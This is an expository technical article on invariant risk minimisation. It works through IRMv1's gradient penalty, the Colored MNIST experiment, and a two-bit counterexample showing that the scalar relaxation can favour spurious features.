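# Optimisation algorithms for invariant risk minimisation and whether they recover invariant predictors

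## Learning a predictor that holds across environments

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a method for training machine-learning models on data from several sources, with the aim that they also predict well on data from new sources. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* to address a common failure, where a model relies on a correlation that happens to hold in its training data and makes errors when that correlation breaks. Their example is a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels. In the training photographs, most cows stand in green pasture and most camels in desert, so a network can reach a low training error by separating green landscapes from beige ones, but it then misclassifies a cow on a beach.

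The remedy depends on keeping data from different environments separate. An environment is one source or condition of data collection, with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. Suppose that 80% of the cow pictures from one country show green pasture, and 90% of those from another do. The background is a spurious feature because its relation to the label, though strong in both countries, changes between them. The shape of the animal is an invariant feature because its relation to the label stays the same. Shuffling the two collections together, as is usual practice, discards the evidence needed to distinguish the two kinds of feature.

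Write $R^e(f)$ for the risk of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$, meaning its expected loss there. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over the pooled data of all environments. IRM has a more demanding target, the out-of-distribution (OOD) risk

$$R^{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}} R^e(f),$$

where $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ contains every environment that could occur, including those that nobody has observed. The training environments $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}$ are only a part of that set, so no one can compute the OOD risk from the data. Some assumption has to bridge the gap, and in IRM it is that a relation which stays fixed across the training environments will stay fixed in the others too.

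### A linear example

Arjovsky and colleagues give an example with two inputs and a numerical label that is small enough to solve by hand. In every environment

$$X_1 = N(0, s), \qquad Y = X_1 + N(0, s), \qquad X_2 = Y + N(0, 1),$$

where each $N(0, s)$ is a separate draw of Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance $s$. The input $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$, and $X_2$ is an effect of it. There are two training environments, one with $s = 10$ and one with $s = 20$, and the loss is squared error.

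Regressing $Y$ on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 for any $s$, since $Y$ is $X_1$ plus independent noise. For $X_2$ alone, the coefficient is the covariance of $X_2$ and $Y$ divided by the variance of $X_2$, which is $2s/(2s+1)$, or 20/21 in one environment and 40/41 in the other. Regressing on both inputs gives coefficients of $1/(s+1)$ on $X_1$ and $s/(s+1)$ on $X_2$, which also vary with $s$. The table also gives the risk of each regression in the environment where it was fitted.

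| Inputs used | Coefficients, $s=10$ | Coefficients, $s=20$ | Risk, $s=10$ | Risk, $s=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (predict zero) | – | – | 20 | 40 |
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| $X_2$ | 20/21 | 40/41 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 1/11, 10/11 | 1/21, 20/21 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The stable regression on $X_1$ has more than ten times the training risk of the unstable ones. $X_2$ is a nearly noiseless copy of the label, including the part that $X_1$ cannot predict, so a method that only minimises training error will rely on it.

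How tightly it holds on is easy to work out. A predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$ has risk

$$s\left[(1-a-b)^2 + (1-b)^2\right] + b^2,$$

which is linear in $s$. With equal amounts of data from the two environments, the average risk is therefore the risk at $s = 15$, and ERM puts 1/16 on $X_1$ and 15/16 on $X_2$. Worst-case training, which minimises the larger of the two risks, does no better: the larger risk is always the one at $s = 20$, so the weight on $X_2$ rises to 20/21. Some robust methods first subtract a baseline from each risk, such as the variance of the label, so that a noisy environment does not dominate. Here that moves the solution to the one for $s = 10$, with 10/11 on $X_2$. Arjovsky and colleagues prove the general point. Under standard regularity conditions, the minimiser of any such worst-case objective is a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks, and in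 this example every weighted average leaves between 10/11 and 20/21 on $X_2$.

Relying on $X_2$ is harmless, and even helpful, within the range of the training environments. But the full set of environments in the example includes any change to the equations that generate $X_1$ and $X_2$, and any noise variance in $Y$ up to a fixed bound. If $X_2$ is set to one million, the ERM predictor adds 937,500 to every prediction, whatever the label. As such changes grow larger, the risk of every linear predictor except $1 \cdot X_1 + 0 \cdot X_2$ goes to infinity.

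Many methods of domain adaptation (adapting a model from one data distribution to another) look for features that have the same distribution in every environment. This also fails here, because $X_1$ has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so these methods would reject the one feature worth keeping. Only the feature's relation to the label has to stay constant.

### Invariant causal prediction

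The idea of using that constancy as a test comes from statistics. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) observe that the distribution of a variable, given all its direct causes, does not change when someone intervenes elsewhere in the system. Their procedure, invariant causal prediction, regresses the label on each subset of the input variables and tests whether the coefficients and the distribution of the residuals are the same across environments. It returns the variables that belong to every subset the test did not reject.

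If the test wrongly rejects a truly invariant subset with probability at most $\alpha$, the set of true causes passes with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Whenever it passes, the intersection of the passing subsets contains only true causes. The procedure therefore names a false cause with probability at most $\alpha$, even when the environments are poorly chosen. It is cautious, though, and with a single environment it returns no causes because the empty set also passes.

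Checking every subset becomes impractical as the number of variables grows, because $p$ variables have $2^p$ subsets. That is about a million for 20 variables and about $10^{236}$ for the 784 pixels of a small greyscale image. Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026), in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data*, avoid listing every subset. They attach a yes-or-no variable to each input and use a branch-and-bound solver, which discards whole groups of subsets once a lower bound shows that none of them can beat the best found so far. This helps with tabular data, but it still selects among given columns, which does not suit images because no single pixel causes the label "cow".

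A second limit of invariant causal prediction is that it requires the residual variance to be the same in every environment. In the linear example, the regression on $X_1$ has a residual variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so with enough data the method rejects $\{X_1\}$ as well as the other three subsets. IRM loosens the requirement on the residuals and learns features instead of selecting variables.

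### The bilevel problem

IRM splits the predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which computes features from the input, and a head $w$, the classifier or regressor applied to those features. The full predictor $w \circ \Phi$ is invariant if the same head $w$ is optimal on top of $\Phi$ in every environment.

For squared error and cross-entropy (the usual loss in classification) this definition has a plain statistical meaning. When nothing restricts the form of the head, the best prediction at a feature value $h$ is the conditional expectation of the label there. One head can then be best everywhere only if

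$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h]$$

for every pair of environments $e, e'$ and every $h$ that occurs in both. For a yes-or-no label the expectation is a probability: among pictures with the same features, the same share must be cows in each country. Restricting the head to linear functions weakens the condition. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that a representation which outputs zero for every input makes all linear heads equally good in all environments, so it passes even where the average label is not zero and a constant would predict better.

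The IRM problem is to find the invariant predictor with the lowest training risk:

$$\min_{w,\, \Phi} \; \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{such that} \quad R^e(w \circ \Phi) = \min_{v} R^e(v \circ \Phi) \;\text{ in each training environment } e.$$

The sum on the left is the outer problem. Each constraint on the right contains an inner problem, which is to fit the best head $v$ to one environment. Problems nested in this way are called bilevel.

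Both parts are necessary, as the linear example makes clear. Take any single linear feature $aX_1 + bX_2$. The best coefficient on it is

$$\frac{s(a+2b)}{s\left[(a+b)^2 + b^2\right] + b^2},$$

which does not depend on $s$ only if $b = 0$ or $a = -2b$. With $b = 0$ the feature is $X_1$, up to scale. With $a = -2b$ the feature is uncorrelated with the label, its best coefficient is zero, and so is every prediction. A representation that keeps both inputs fails, because its best heads differ. That leaves two invariant linear predictors, the regression on $X_1$ and the zero predictor, and invariance alone gives no reason to prefer the useful one. The outer risk does: summed over the two environments it is 30 for $X_1$ and 60 for zero. ERM reaches a sum of 1.875, so the constraint is expensive in training error, and deliberately so.

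The constraint also takes a lot of computation to check, because each new $\Phi$ requires fitting a head in every environment and comparing the results. A training run of 10,000 updates on three environments would need 30,000 fits. Ordinary gradients provide no direction from an unacceptable $\Phi$ to an acceptable one. In the example, the representation $(X_1, cX_2)$ satisfies the constraint at $c = 0$ and violates it at every other value, however small, because the inner fits scale $X_2$ back up.

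Bilevel problems are hard in general. *An Introduction to Bi-level Optimization* (Zhang, Khanduri and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which the problem at each level is convex, but substituting the inner solution into the outer objective leaves $-\theta^2$ to minimise, which is not convex. The tutorial concentrates on a better-behaved class of problems with a unique inner solution. IRM falls outside this class when $\Phi$ discards everything, because all heads then have the same loss. IRM also requires several inner problems to share a solution, which they do not for most representations. Practical algorithms therefore solve a different problem. The best known, IRMv1, replaces the inner fits with a penalty on a gradient.

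### Three questions to ask of an algorithm

Lopez-Paz (2026), who proposed IRM with three co-authors, writes in *Against All Likelihood* that the empirical evidence for IRM as a better alternative to ERM was limited. Poor results like this can arise at different points between the data and the trained model, and the fix depends on where they arise.

A solver may not reach the minimum of its objective. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that even their simplified problem for linear predictors is non-convex and sensitive to the starting point. The zero predictor, which is useless, also satisfies the problem's constraints. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) attributes sub-optimal solutions to how researchers had been training IRM models, and recommends smaller batches of data.

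The relaxation question is whether that minimum satisfies the original IRM constraint. An algorithm can minimise the penalised objective exactly and still violate the constraint if the penalty is too light to force the weight on $X_2$ to zero. With no penalty, the objective is ERM. Even a heavy penalty does not guarantee that the constraint holds if the condition it enforces is weaker than requiring one head to be optimal in every environment.

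The identification question is whether the constraint picks out the intended predictor, which uses all the invariant features and no spurious ones. Suppose both training environments had $s = 10$. The regression on both inputs would then have coefficients 1/11 and 10/11 in each environment, satisfy the IRM constraint exactly, and have the lowest risk of any predictor. A perfect solver for the exact bilevel problem would return this regression, which puts nearly all its weight on the spurious input. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classifiers, accordingly treats variation in the spurious correlations as something the experimenter must build into the training environments. The number of environments also matters, because in the linear theory of Arjovsky and colleagues each sufficiently different environment removes only one degree of freedom from the set of invariant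 solutions.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, lists both a badly solved non-convex problem and environment labels that do not expose the mechanism as failures. Either can leave a model relying on the background of the photograph, so test accuracy alone does not distinguish them. More computation or a better solver may fix the first, but the second calls for different data.

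## IRMv1, the gradient penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the repeated fits of the best head in the exact IRM problem with a penalty that needs only one derivative per environment. Their derivation includes two earlier versions that do not work, and why they fail explains the odd form of the final version, in which the head is the number 1.

### From distances to normal equations

The derivation starts by turning the hard constraint into a price. Instead of requiring the head $w$ to be optimal everywhere, the objective becomes

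$$\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} \left[ R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda \, D(w, \Phi, e) \right],$$

where $D$ measures how far $w$ is from being the best head in environment $e$. The penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly such violations count against training risk. Gradient descent needs a $D$ that changes smoothly with both $w$ and $\Phi$.

For a linear head and squared error, least squares gives the best head in closed form:

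$$w^e_\Phi = \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\right]^{-1} \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e)Y^e\right].$$

The obvious measure is then the squared distance $D_{\mathrm{dist}} = \|w - w^e_\Phi\|^2$. To see how it behaves, take the representation $(X_1, cX_2)$ from the linear example again, which is invariant only at $c = 0$, with the head $w = (1, 0)$. For any other $c$, the best predictor puts a coefficient of $s/(s+1)$ on $X_2$. The feature is $cX_2$, so the head has to supply $s/(c(s+1))$, which grows without limit as $c$ shrinks. Adding the error in the first coefficient gives

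$$D_{\mathrm{dist}} = \left(\frac{s}{s+1}\right)^2 \left(1 + \frac{1}{c^2}\right) \quad \text{for } c \neq 0,$$

while at $c = 0$ the head $(1,0)$ is one of the best heads and the distance is zero. The penalty therefore explodes on the way to the invariant representation and drops to zero only on arrival. Gradient descent that starts at any other value of $c$ moves away from zero, towards more reliance on $X_2$.

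Arjovsky and colleagues describe the distance as approaching zero when $c$ is large. With the head held at $(1,0)$, the formula shows that this is true only of the part due to the second coefficient. The error in the first coefficient remains and totals about 1.73 over the two environments. The slope still has the wrong sign. Arjovsky and colleagues also tried heavily regularising the least-squares fits, but this did not remove the problem.

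The trouble comes from the matrix inverse. Multiplying through by the matrix removes it and leaves a measure of how badly $w$ violates the normal equations, the linear equations that define a least-squares solution:

$$D_{\mathrm{lin}} = \left\| \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\right] w - \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e)Y^e\right] \right\|^2.$$

This penalty is zero exactly when $w$ is a best head in environment $e$, and it is a polynomial in the entries of $w$ and $\Phi$. In the example it equals $c^2 s^2$, a parabola in $c$ with its minimum at $c = 0$. The table gives both penalties, summed over the environments with $s = 10$ and $s = 20$.

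| $c$ | $D_{\mathrm{dist}}$ | $D_{\mathrm{lin}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 17,336 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 175 | 5 |
| 1 | 3.47 | 500 |
| 10 | 1.75 | 50,000 |

### Why the head is fixed at 1

If training can change the head as well as the representation, an optimiser can keep reducing the new penalty without making the predictor more invariant. Multiplying every feature by $\gamma$ and dividing the head by $\gamma$ leaves the predictions and the risk unchanged but multiplies $D_{\mathrm{lin}}$ by $\gamma^2$. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the penalty falls to a ten-thousandth of its original value.

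The head can undo any invertible change to the features, so it can take any non-zero value without loss of generality. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore fix the head in advance and look for a representation on which it is optimal in every environment. For linear heads, the solutions of this penalised problem tend to solutions of the original IRM problem as $\lambda$ goes to infinity.

One permitted choice is $w = (1, 0, \dots, 0)$, which ignores every feature except the first. That looks like cheating, but it means that the representation may as well output a single number, the prediction itself, with a head equal to 1. Since $D_{\mathrm{lin}}$ is then, up to a factor of four, the squared derivative of the risk with respect to the head, the same recipe extends to other losses. The result is IRMv1:

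$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole predictor, and $w$ is a dummy variable used only for differentiation. If the derivative with respect to $w$ is zero in an environment, no rescaling of the output would lower the risk there, which is the scalar constraint. In classification the output is a logit (the log of the odds that the model assigns to a class), so scaling it changes how confident the predictions are. A model that relies on a spurious feature will typically be too confident where the feature is weakly related to the label and not confident enough where the relation is strong, and both errors raise the penalty. When the model has several outputs, IRMv1 multiplies all of them by the same $w$.

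A zero derivative guarantees that the head is optimal only if the risk is convex in the head. Arjovsky (2019), in his doctoral thesis *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, points out that linear heads with squared error or cross-entropy meet this condition. With a nonlinear head, a zero gradient could occur at a saddle point, and he calls the design of penalties for such heads a completely open research problem. He adds that linear heads also help when two environments produce feature values that do not overlap, so that their conditional expectations cannot be compared directly. If those expectations are linear, each can be estimated where there is data and extended to the rest.

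The drawback is that the test is weaker, so the all-zero representation passes it. Other predictors can also pass even though the label's probability at a given output differs between environments, because a test based on one scale factor can miss such differences. Arjovsky and colleagues expected the risk term to rule out these predictors but left open whether it always does. A later counterexample with two binary features shows that it sometimes fails to.

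### What the scalar constraint means for linear predictors

For linear models the switch to a scalar head has an exact justification. Write the predictor as a vector $v$ of coefficients on the $d$ inputs, and let each risk $R^e(v)$ be convex and differentiable. Theorem 4 of Arjovsky and colleagues establishes that $v$ is an invariant predictor, for some linear representation and some head on top of it, if and only if

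$$v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0 \quad \text{in every environment } e.$$

The left-hand side is the derivative that IRMv1 squares. It is the rate at which the risk changes when all the coefficients are scaled up by the same factor.

To prove this, suppose $v = \Phi^\top w$ and $w$ is the best head on $\Phi$ in environment $e$. The derivative of the risk with respect to the head, $\Phi \nabla R^e(v)$, is then zero, and multiplying it by $w^\top$ gives the condition. For the converse, suppose the condition holds, so every risk gradient is orthogonal to $v$. We can then choose a $\Phi$ that keeps the direction of $v$ and discards the gradient directions. Some head on this $\Phi$ produces $v$, and no change to that head can lower the risk in any environment, because $\Phi$ has discarded every direction that would lower it.

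The simplest such $\Phi$ computes one feature, the prediction $v^\top X$. Others may keep more features, up to everything orthogonal to the gradients. The rank of $\Phi$, its number of independent features, matters for unseen environments because Arjovsky and colleagues' theory of generalisation requires fewer training environments when the rank can be higher.

In the linear example, the causal predictor $v = (1, 0)$ has risk gradient $(0, -2s)$. This gradient is far from zero because adding some of $X_2$ would reduce the risk steeply in both environments. But it is orthogonal to $v$, so changing a head that uses only $X_1$ would not reduce the risk.

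With squared error, each condition is a quadratic equation whose solutions form an ellipsoid in the space of coefficients. Completing the square shows that the ellipsoid's centre is halfway between the zero predictor and the least-squares solution for that environment, and that it passes through both. The invariant predictors are the points where the ellipsoids of all the environments meet. With 100 inputs and two environments, this intersection would usually still have 98 dimensions, so the risk term determines which of many candidates is selected.

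The intersection can also consist of separate pieces, one of which contains the zero predictor. A straight line between two acceptable predictors may then pass through unacceptable ones, so the problem is non-convex even for linear models.

### Solving the linear example

With two inputs and two environments, the ellipses can be worked out by hand. For a predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$, the condition is

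$$s\left(a^2 + 2ab + 2b^2 - a - 2b\right) + b^2 = 0.$$

The equation must hold for both $s = 10$ and $s = 20$. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the bracket is zero, which leaves $b^2 = 0$. With $b = 0$ the bracket becomes $a^2 - a$, so $a$ is either 0 or 1. The scalar constraint therefore admits the same two predictors as the exact IRM constraint, the causal predictor and the zero predictor. The zero predictor again has higher risk, so in this example minimising the risk under the hard scalar constraint still gives the intended solution. The same argument works for any two different noise levels.

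The causal predictor can be hard to reach by descent. The summed penalty is 125 at $(0.5, 0)$, halfway between the two solutions, so a large $\lambda$ creates a barrier between them. The penalty also has a nearly flat valley beside the causal predictor, because the two ellipses touch there without crossing. At $(0.9831, 0.1)$ the summed penalty is only 0.0008, but the summed risk is 24.5, compared with 30 at the causal predictor. $\lambda$ must therefore exceed about 6,800 for the objective to be lower at the causal predictor than at this point. The sample program that Arjovsky and colleagues print for a version of the example with two causes and two effects multiplies the risk by $10^{-5}$ and leaves the penalty unchanged, which is equivalent to $\lambda = 100{,}000$.

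### Estimating the penalty from batches

Neural networks usually train on small random batches, and here a naive implementation of IRMv1 goes wrong. Let $g$ be the derivative of the loss on one example with respect to the dummy head. The penalty is the square of its mean, $(\mathbb{E}[g])^2$. If $\bar g$ is the average over a batch of $b$ independent examples, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\bar g^{\,2}\right] = (\mathbb{E}[g])^2 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(g)}{b}.$$

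Squaring the average from a single batch thus overestimates the penalty, by an amount that depends on the predictor. In the linear example, the causal predictor has a true penalty of zero, but its $g$ has a variance of $4s^2$. With batches of 100, the expected estimate of its penalty is 4 in one environment and 16 in the other. The zero predictor always outputs zero, so its $g$ is zero for every example and its penalty is not overestimated. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 1.5, the overestimate for the causal predictor outweighs its advantage in risk, and the zero predictor has the lower estimated objective.

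The remedy is to take two separate batches from the same environment and multiply their average derivatives. The two averages are independent, so the expectation of their product is the product of their expectations, which is the true penalty. Individual estimates can still be negative. The formula in the paper pairs each example in one batch with an example in the other and sums the products of their derivatives, which gives the penalty up to a constant factor. The sample program shuffles the data, averages the derivatives over the even and the odd positions, and multiplies the two averages. This has lower variance than the paper's formula for the same number of examples.

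### The synthetic experiment

Arjovsky and colleagues first tested IRMv1 on a larger version of the linear example, with ten causes and ten effects of the label. They varied the design in three ways, which gave eight setups. The environment changed either the noise in the label or the noise in the effects. In half of the setups, ten hidden variables influenced the causes, the label and the effects, which breaks the assumption that the observed causes account for everything the inputs share with the label. The learner saw either the variables themselves or a rotated version in which every column mixed causes and effects.

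Each experiment had three environments, with the noise parameter set to 0.2, 2 and 5, and a sample size of 1,000. Arjovsky and colleagues used the third environment to choose $\lambda$, and compared IRMv1 with ERM and invariant causal prediction. After undoing any scrambling, they measured the squared error in the coefficients on the causes and the size of the coefficients on the effects, which should be zero.

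"Invariant Risk Minimization" reports that IRMv1 estimated the coefficients on both causes and effects most accurately in all eight setups, in most cases with errors orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. Invariant causal prediction kept the weights on the effects small but made large errors on the causes, because it tended to reject most variables. It is at a particular disadvantage when the variables are scrambled, since no subset of the mixed columns separates causes from effects.

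The true coefficients are known in this experiment, so it measures recovery directly instead of inferring it from test accuracy. IRMv1 also did well with fewer environments than the linear theory in the same paper requires. But the model was linear, like the process that generated the data, and the choice of $\lambda$ used an environment with its own noise level, which a practitioner may not have to set aside.

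### Colored MNIST

The second experiment, Colored MNIST, became a standard test for invariant learning. MNIST is a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues turned it into a two-class problem with a built-in spurious feature, in three steps:

1. An image gets the preliminary label 0 if its digit is between 0 and 4, and 1 if it is between 5 and 9.
2. The final label is the preliminary one, flipped with probability 0.25.
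3. The colour, red for 1 and green for 0, copies the final label except for a random flip. The probability of that flip is 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.

The shape of the digit therefore predicts the label with at most 75% accuracy in every environment. Colour predicts it with 80% and 90% accuracy in the two training environments, but with only 10% in the test environment, where the relation is reversed. Without the label noise in the second step, shape would predict the label perfectly and ERM would have little reason to use colour.

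The model was a multilayer perceptron, a neural network with no special treatment of images. The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation over ten runs. The greyscale model is an ERM network trained on images without colour, so it is invariant by construction. The last two rows are theoretical values.

| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
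| IRMv1 | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Best invariant predictor | 75 | 75 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 |

ERM failed as intended. Its training accuracy was higher than the 85% that colour and shape together allow on average, so the network must also have memorised some of the label noise. IRMv1's accuracy was almost 17 points lower than ERM's in training and about 50 points higher in the test environment.

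The greyscale model beats IRMv1 by about six points, which seems more than the slight improvement Arjovsky and colleagues describe, given that the problem's ceiling is 75%. Accuracy also drops by 3.9 points from training to test for IRMv1 but only 0.5 for the greyscale model, which suggests that the IRMv1 network still made some use of colour.

Arjovsky and colleagues plotted the share of images with label 1 at each value of the network's output, separately for each environment. For an invariant predictor, the curves coincide. IRMv1's curves were much closer together than ERM's, but they separated at extreme outputs, where the researchers suspected a shortage of data. They also noted that a linear head could not always describe the curves, and that nonlinear invariance might help in those cases. The scalar constraint applies to one derivative per environment, so two curves of different shapes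 can both satisfy it.

The result shows that, with only two training environments, a gradient penalty can steer a nonlinear network away from a feature that dominates the training data. It is weaker evidence that IRM is better than rival methods. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that methods that match the distribution of features within each class could in principle solve the task equally well, because the digits and the balance of labels are the same in all three environments. IRM would have the advantage if the mix of digits changed.

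### How λ rises during training

The IRMv1 formula has a single constant $\lambda$, but the released code for Colored MNIST changes it during training. The weight is 1 for the first 190 of 501 steps, then jumps to a value on the order of 100,000 (191,257 in a later adaptation of the code). From that point the code also divides the whole loss by $\lambda$ to keep the gradients in a reasonable range, which shrinks the risk term to almost nothing. Each step uses all 25,000 images of each training environment, so the code can square one derivative per environment without the batch noise described above.

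A calculation from the flip probabilities shows that the initial weight of 1 has hardly any effect. The ideal ERM classifier, which combines shape and colour, has an average cross-entropy of 0.354 and an average penalty of 0.0033. An ideal classifier that uses shape alone has a cross-entropy of 0.562 and no penalty. The shape-only classifier has the lower total loss only when $\lambda$ is above about 62. The first phase is therefore nearly the same as ordinary training, and the network learns useful features before the penalty dominates the loss.

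The order matters because a network that always outputs zero also has no penalty. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent attempt to reproduce the Colored MNIST result, reports this problem. When the penalty was too heavy relative to the risk, the network converged to the same output for every image, accuracy stayed at 50% in all environments, and training could not recover. When the penalty was too light, the outcome resembled ERM, with more than 80% accuracy in training and about 10% in the test environment. Starting the penalty weight at zero and raising it gradually with each pass through the data helped most.

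That reproduction reached more than 70% accuracy in training and more than 60% in testing, close to the published figures, but only after a long search over settings, and the results still varied considerably with the random seed. Training also stopped once accuracy was acceptable in all environments, including the test environment. The programmer admitted that this was bad practice but had found no principled stopping rule based on the training environments alone. Stopping on test accuracy shows only that training passes through a good predictor, not that the objective leads to one. The suggested alternative was to reserve another environment for deciding when to stop.

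## A two-bit example in which IRMv1 is worse than ordinary training

Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether a predictor could satisfy the scalar constraint, have a low training risk and still rely on a spurious feature. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that it can. The paper reduces Colored MNIST to two binary features, a problem that can be solved by hand. A poor result therefore cannot be due to a bad optimiser or too little data, so the example tests the relaxation itself.

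### Two bits in place of a picture

The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first input, $X_1$, stands for the shape of the digit. It equals $Y$ except for a flip with probability $\alpha$, which is the same in every environment. The second input, $X_2$, stands for colour. It equals $Y$ except for an independent flip with probability $\beta$, which varies between environments. Colored MNIST corresponds to $\alpha = 0.25$, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $0.2$ in the two training environments and $0.9$ in the test environment.

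The loss is half the squared error, so the zero predictor has a loss of 0.5. Reversing the signs of the label and both bits leaves each environment's distribution unchanged, so the calculations below use predictors that change sign when both bits do. These all have the form $f = aX_1 + bX_2$. The correlations of the two bits with the label are $A = 1 - 2\alpha$ and $B = 1 - 2\beta$. The intended predictor is $A X_1$, the average label given the first bit, and its loss is $(1 - A^2)/2$ whatever the value of $\beta$.

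No rescaling of $f$ lowers the risk exactly when $\mathbb{E}[f^2] = \mathbb{E}[fY]$. Written out and sorted by powers of $B$, this is

$$\left(a^2 + b^2 - aA\right) + b\,(2aA - 1)\,B = 0.$$

If the equation holds for two different values of $B$, both brackets must contribute nothing: $a^2 + b^2 = aA$, and either $b = 0$ or $a = 1/(2A)$. Taking $b = 0$ gives the zero predictor and the intended one. Taking $a = 1/(2A)$ gives

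$$b = \pm\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{4A^2}},$$

which is real and non-zero only if $A^2 > 1/2$. For a bit that is right more often than not, that means $\alpha$ below about 0.146.

At the Colored MNIST value of 0.25, only the zero predictor and $0.5X_1$ satisfy the scalar constraint, so there are no extra solutions. $0.5X_1$ has the lower training risk (0.375 against 0.5), so the relaxed and full IRM problems have the same solution. ERM relies mostly on colour and has a loss of 0.985 at $\beta = 0.9$. Success on the standard benchmark is therefore not evidence that the relaxation is safe in general.

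### A more reliable stable bit

Now let $\alpha = 0.1$ and let the training environments have $\beta = 0.2$ and $0.25$. Because 0.1 is below the cutoff, the scalar constraint has two more solutions, $0.625X_1 \pm 0.331X_2$, even though the problem looks easier, with shape right 90% of the time and colour only 80% or 75%. The solution with the plus sign has a lower training risk than the intended predictor. The table gives each predictor's output when $X_1 = 1$; for $X_1 = -1$ the signs are reversed.

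| Method | Output, bits agree | Output, bits differ | Mean training loss | Loss at $\beta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full IRM | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| ERM | 0.9375 | 0.4464 | 0.156 | 0.304 |
| Scalar constraint | 0.9557 | 0.2943 | 0.159 | 0.382 |

Kamath and colleagues report losses of 0.18, 0.28 and 0.38 for the last column. The ERM figure of 0.28 appears to be an error, because it is the ERM predictor's loss at $\beta = 0.8$. The order of the three methods is the same either way.

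The scalar constraint does worse than no constraint because it puts more weight on colour, 0.331 against 0.246 for ERM. When the bits agree, IRMv1's output of 0.9557 amounts to 98% confidence in the label they share, but at $\beta = 0.9$ that label is right only half the time.

The next table is a check that this predictor passes the test. It splits each training environment by whether the bits agree, and again gives the average label when $X_1 = 1$.

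| Environment and group | Share of examples | Average label | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 0.2$, agree | 0.74 | 0.946 | 0.9557 |
| $\beta = 0.2$, differ | 0.26 | 0.385 | 0.2943 |
| $\beta = 0.25$, agree | 0.70 | 0.929 | 0.9557 |
| $\beta = 0.25$, differ | 0.30 | 0.500 | 0.2943 |

For $\beta = 0.2$,

$$\mathbb{E}[f^2] = 0.74 \times 0.9557^2 + 0.26 \times 0.2943^2 \approx 0.698,$$

$$\mathbb{E}[fY] = 0.74 \times 0.9557 \times 0.946 + 0.26 \times 0.2943 \times 0.385 \approx 0.698.$$

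For $\beta = 0.25$, the same sums both equal 0.665. The predictor satisfies the scalar constraint in each environment, but it violates the full IRM constraint because the average label at a given output differs between environments.

The output is too high when the bits agree and too low when they differ. Scaling $f$ down would correct the first error and worsen the second, and at a factor of 1 the two effects cancel exactly. A head that could adjust the two outputs separately would lower the risk, and its adjustments would differ between the two environments. Being optimal under rescaling is therefore a weaker property than being optimal among all heads.

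Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, attribute the flaw to how IRM compares environments. With unrestricted heads and squared error, the condition in each environment is $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f] = f$, so for a given output $f$, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f]$ must be the same in every environment. The scalar version, $\mathbb{E}[fY] = \mathbb{E}[f^2]$, allows both sides to differ between environments. In the example, $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$ is 0.698 in one environment and 0.665 in the other.

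### More environments and heavier penalties

Kamath and colleagues prove that adding more environments does not rule out the bad predictor, as long as they all share the same $\alpha$, because the equation above holds for every $B$ once both brackets vanish. The predictor even satisfies the scalar constraint in the test environment with $\beta = 0.9$, where its loss is more than twice that of the intended predictor.

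More generally, for a fixed predictor, $\mathbb{E}[f^2] - \mathbb{E}[fY]$ is an average over the data, so it is linear in the probabilities of the different examples. Every two-bit environment with the same $\alpha$ is a weighted combination of the first two, with weights that may be negative. If the quantity is zero in the first two environments, it is therefore zero in all the others. Conditional averages such as $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f]$ are ratios and are not linear in these probabilities, which is why the full constraint still rules out the predictor.

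New environments can help through the risk term, though. Adding the environment with $\beta = 0.9$ to the training set would make colour nearly uninformative on average, so the intended predictor would have the lowest risk of the four solutions. Adding environments with $\beta$ between 0.2 and 0.25 would not change which solution is chosen, no matter how many were added.

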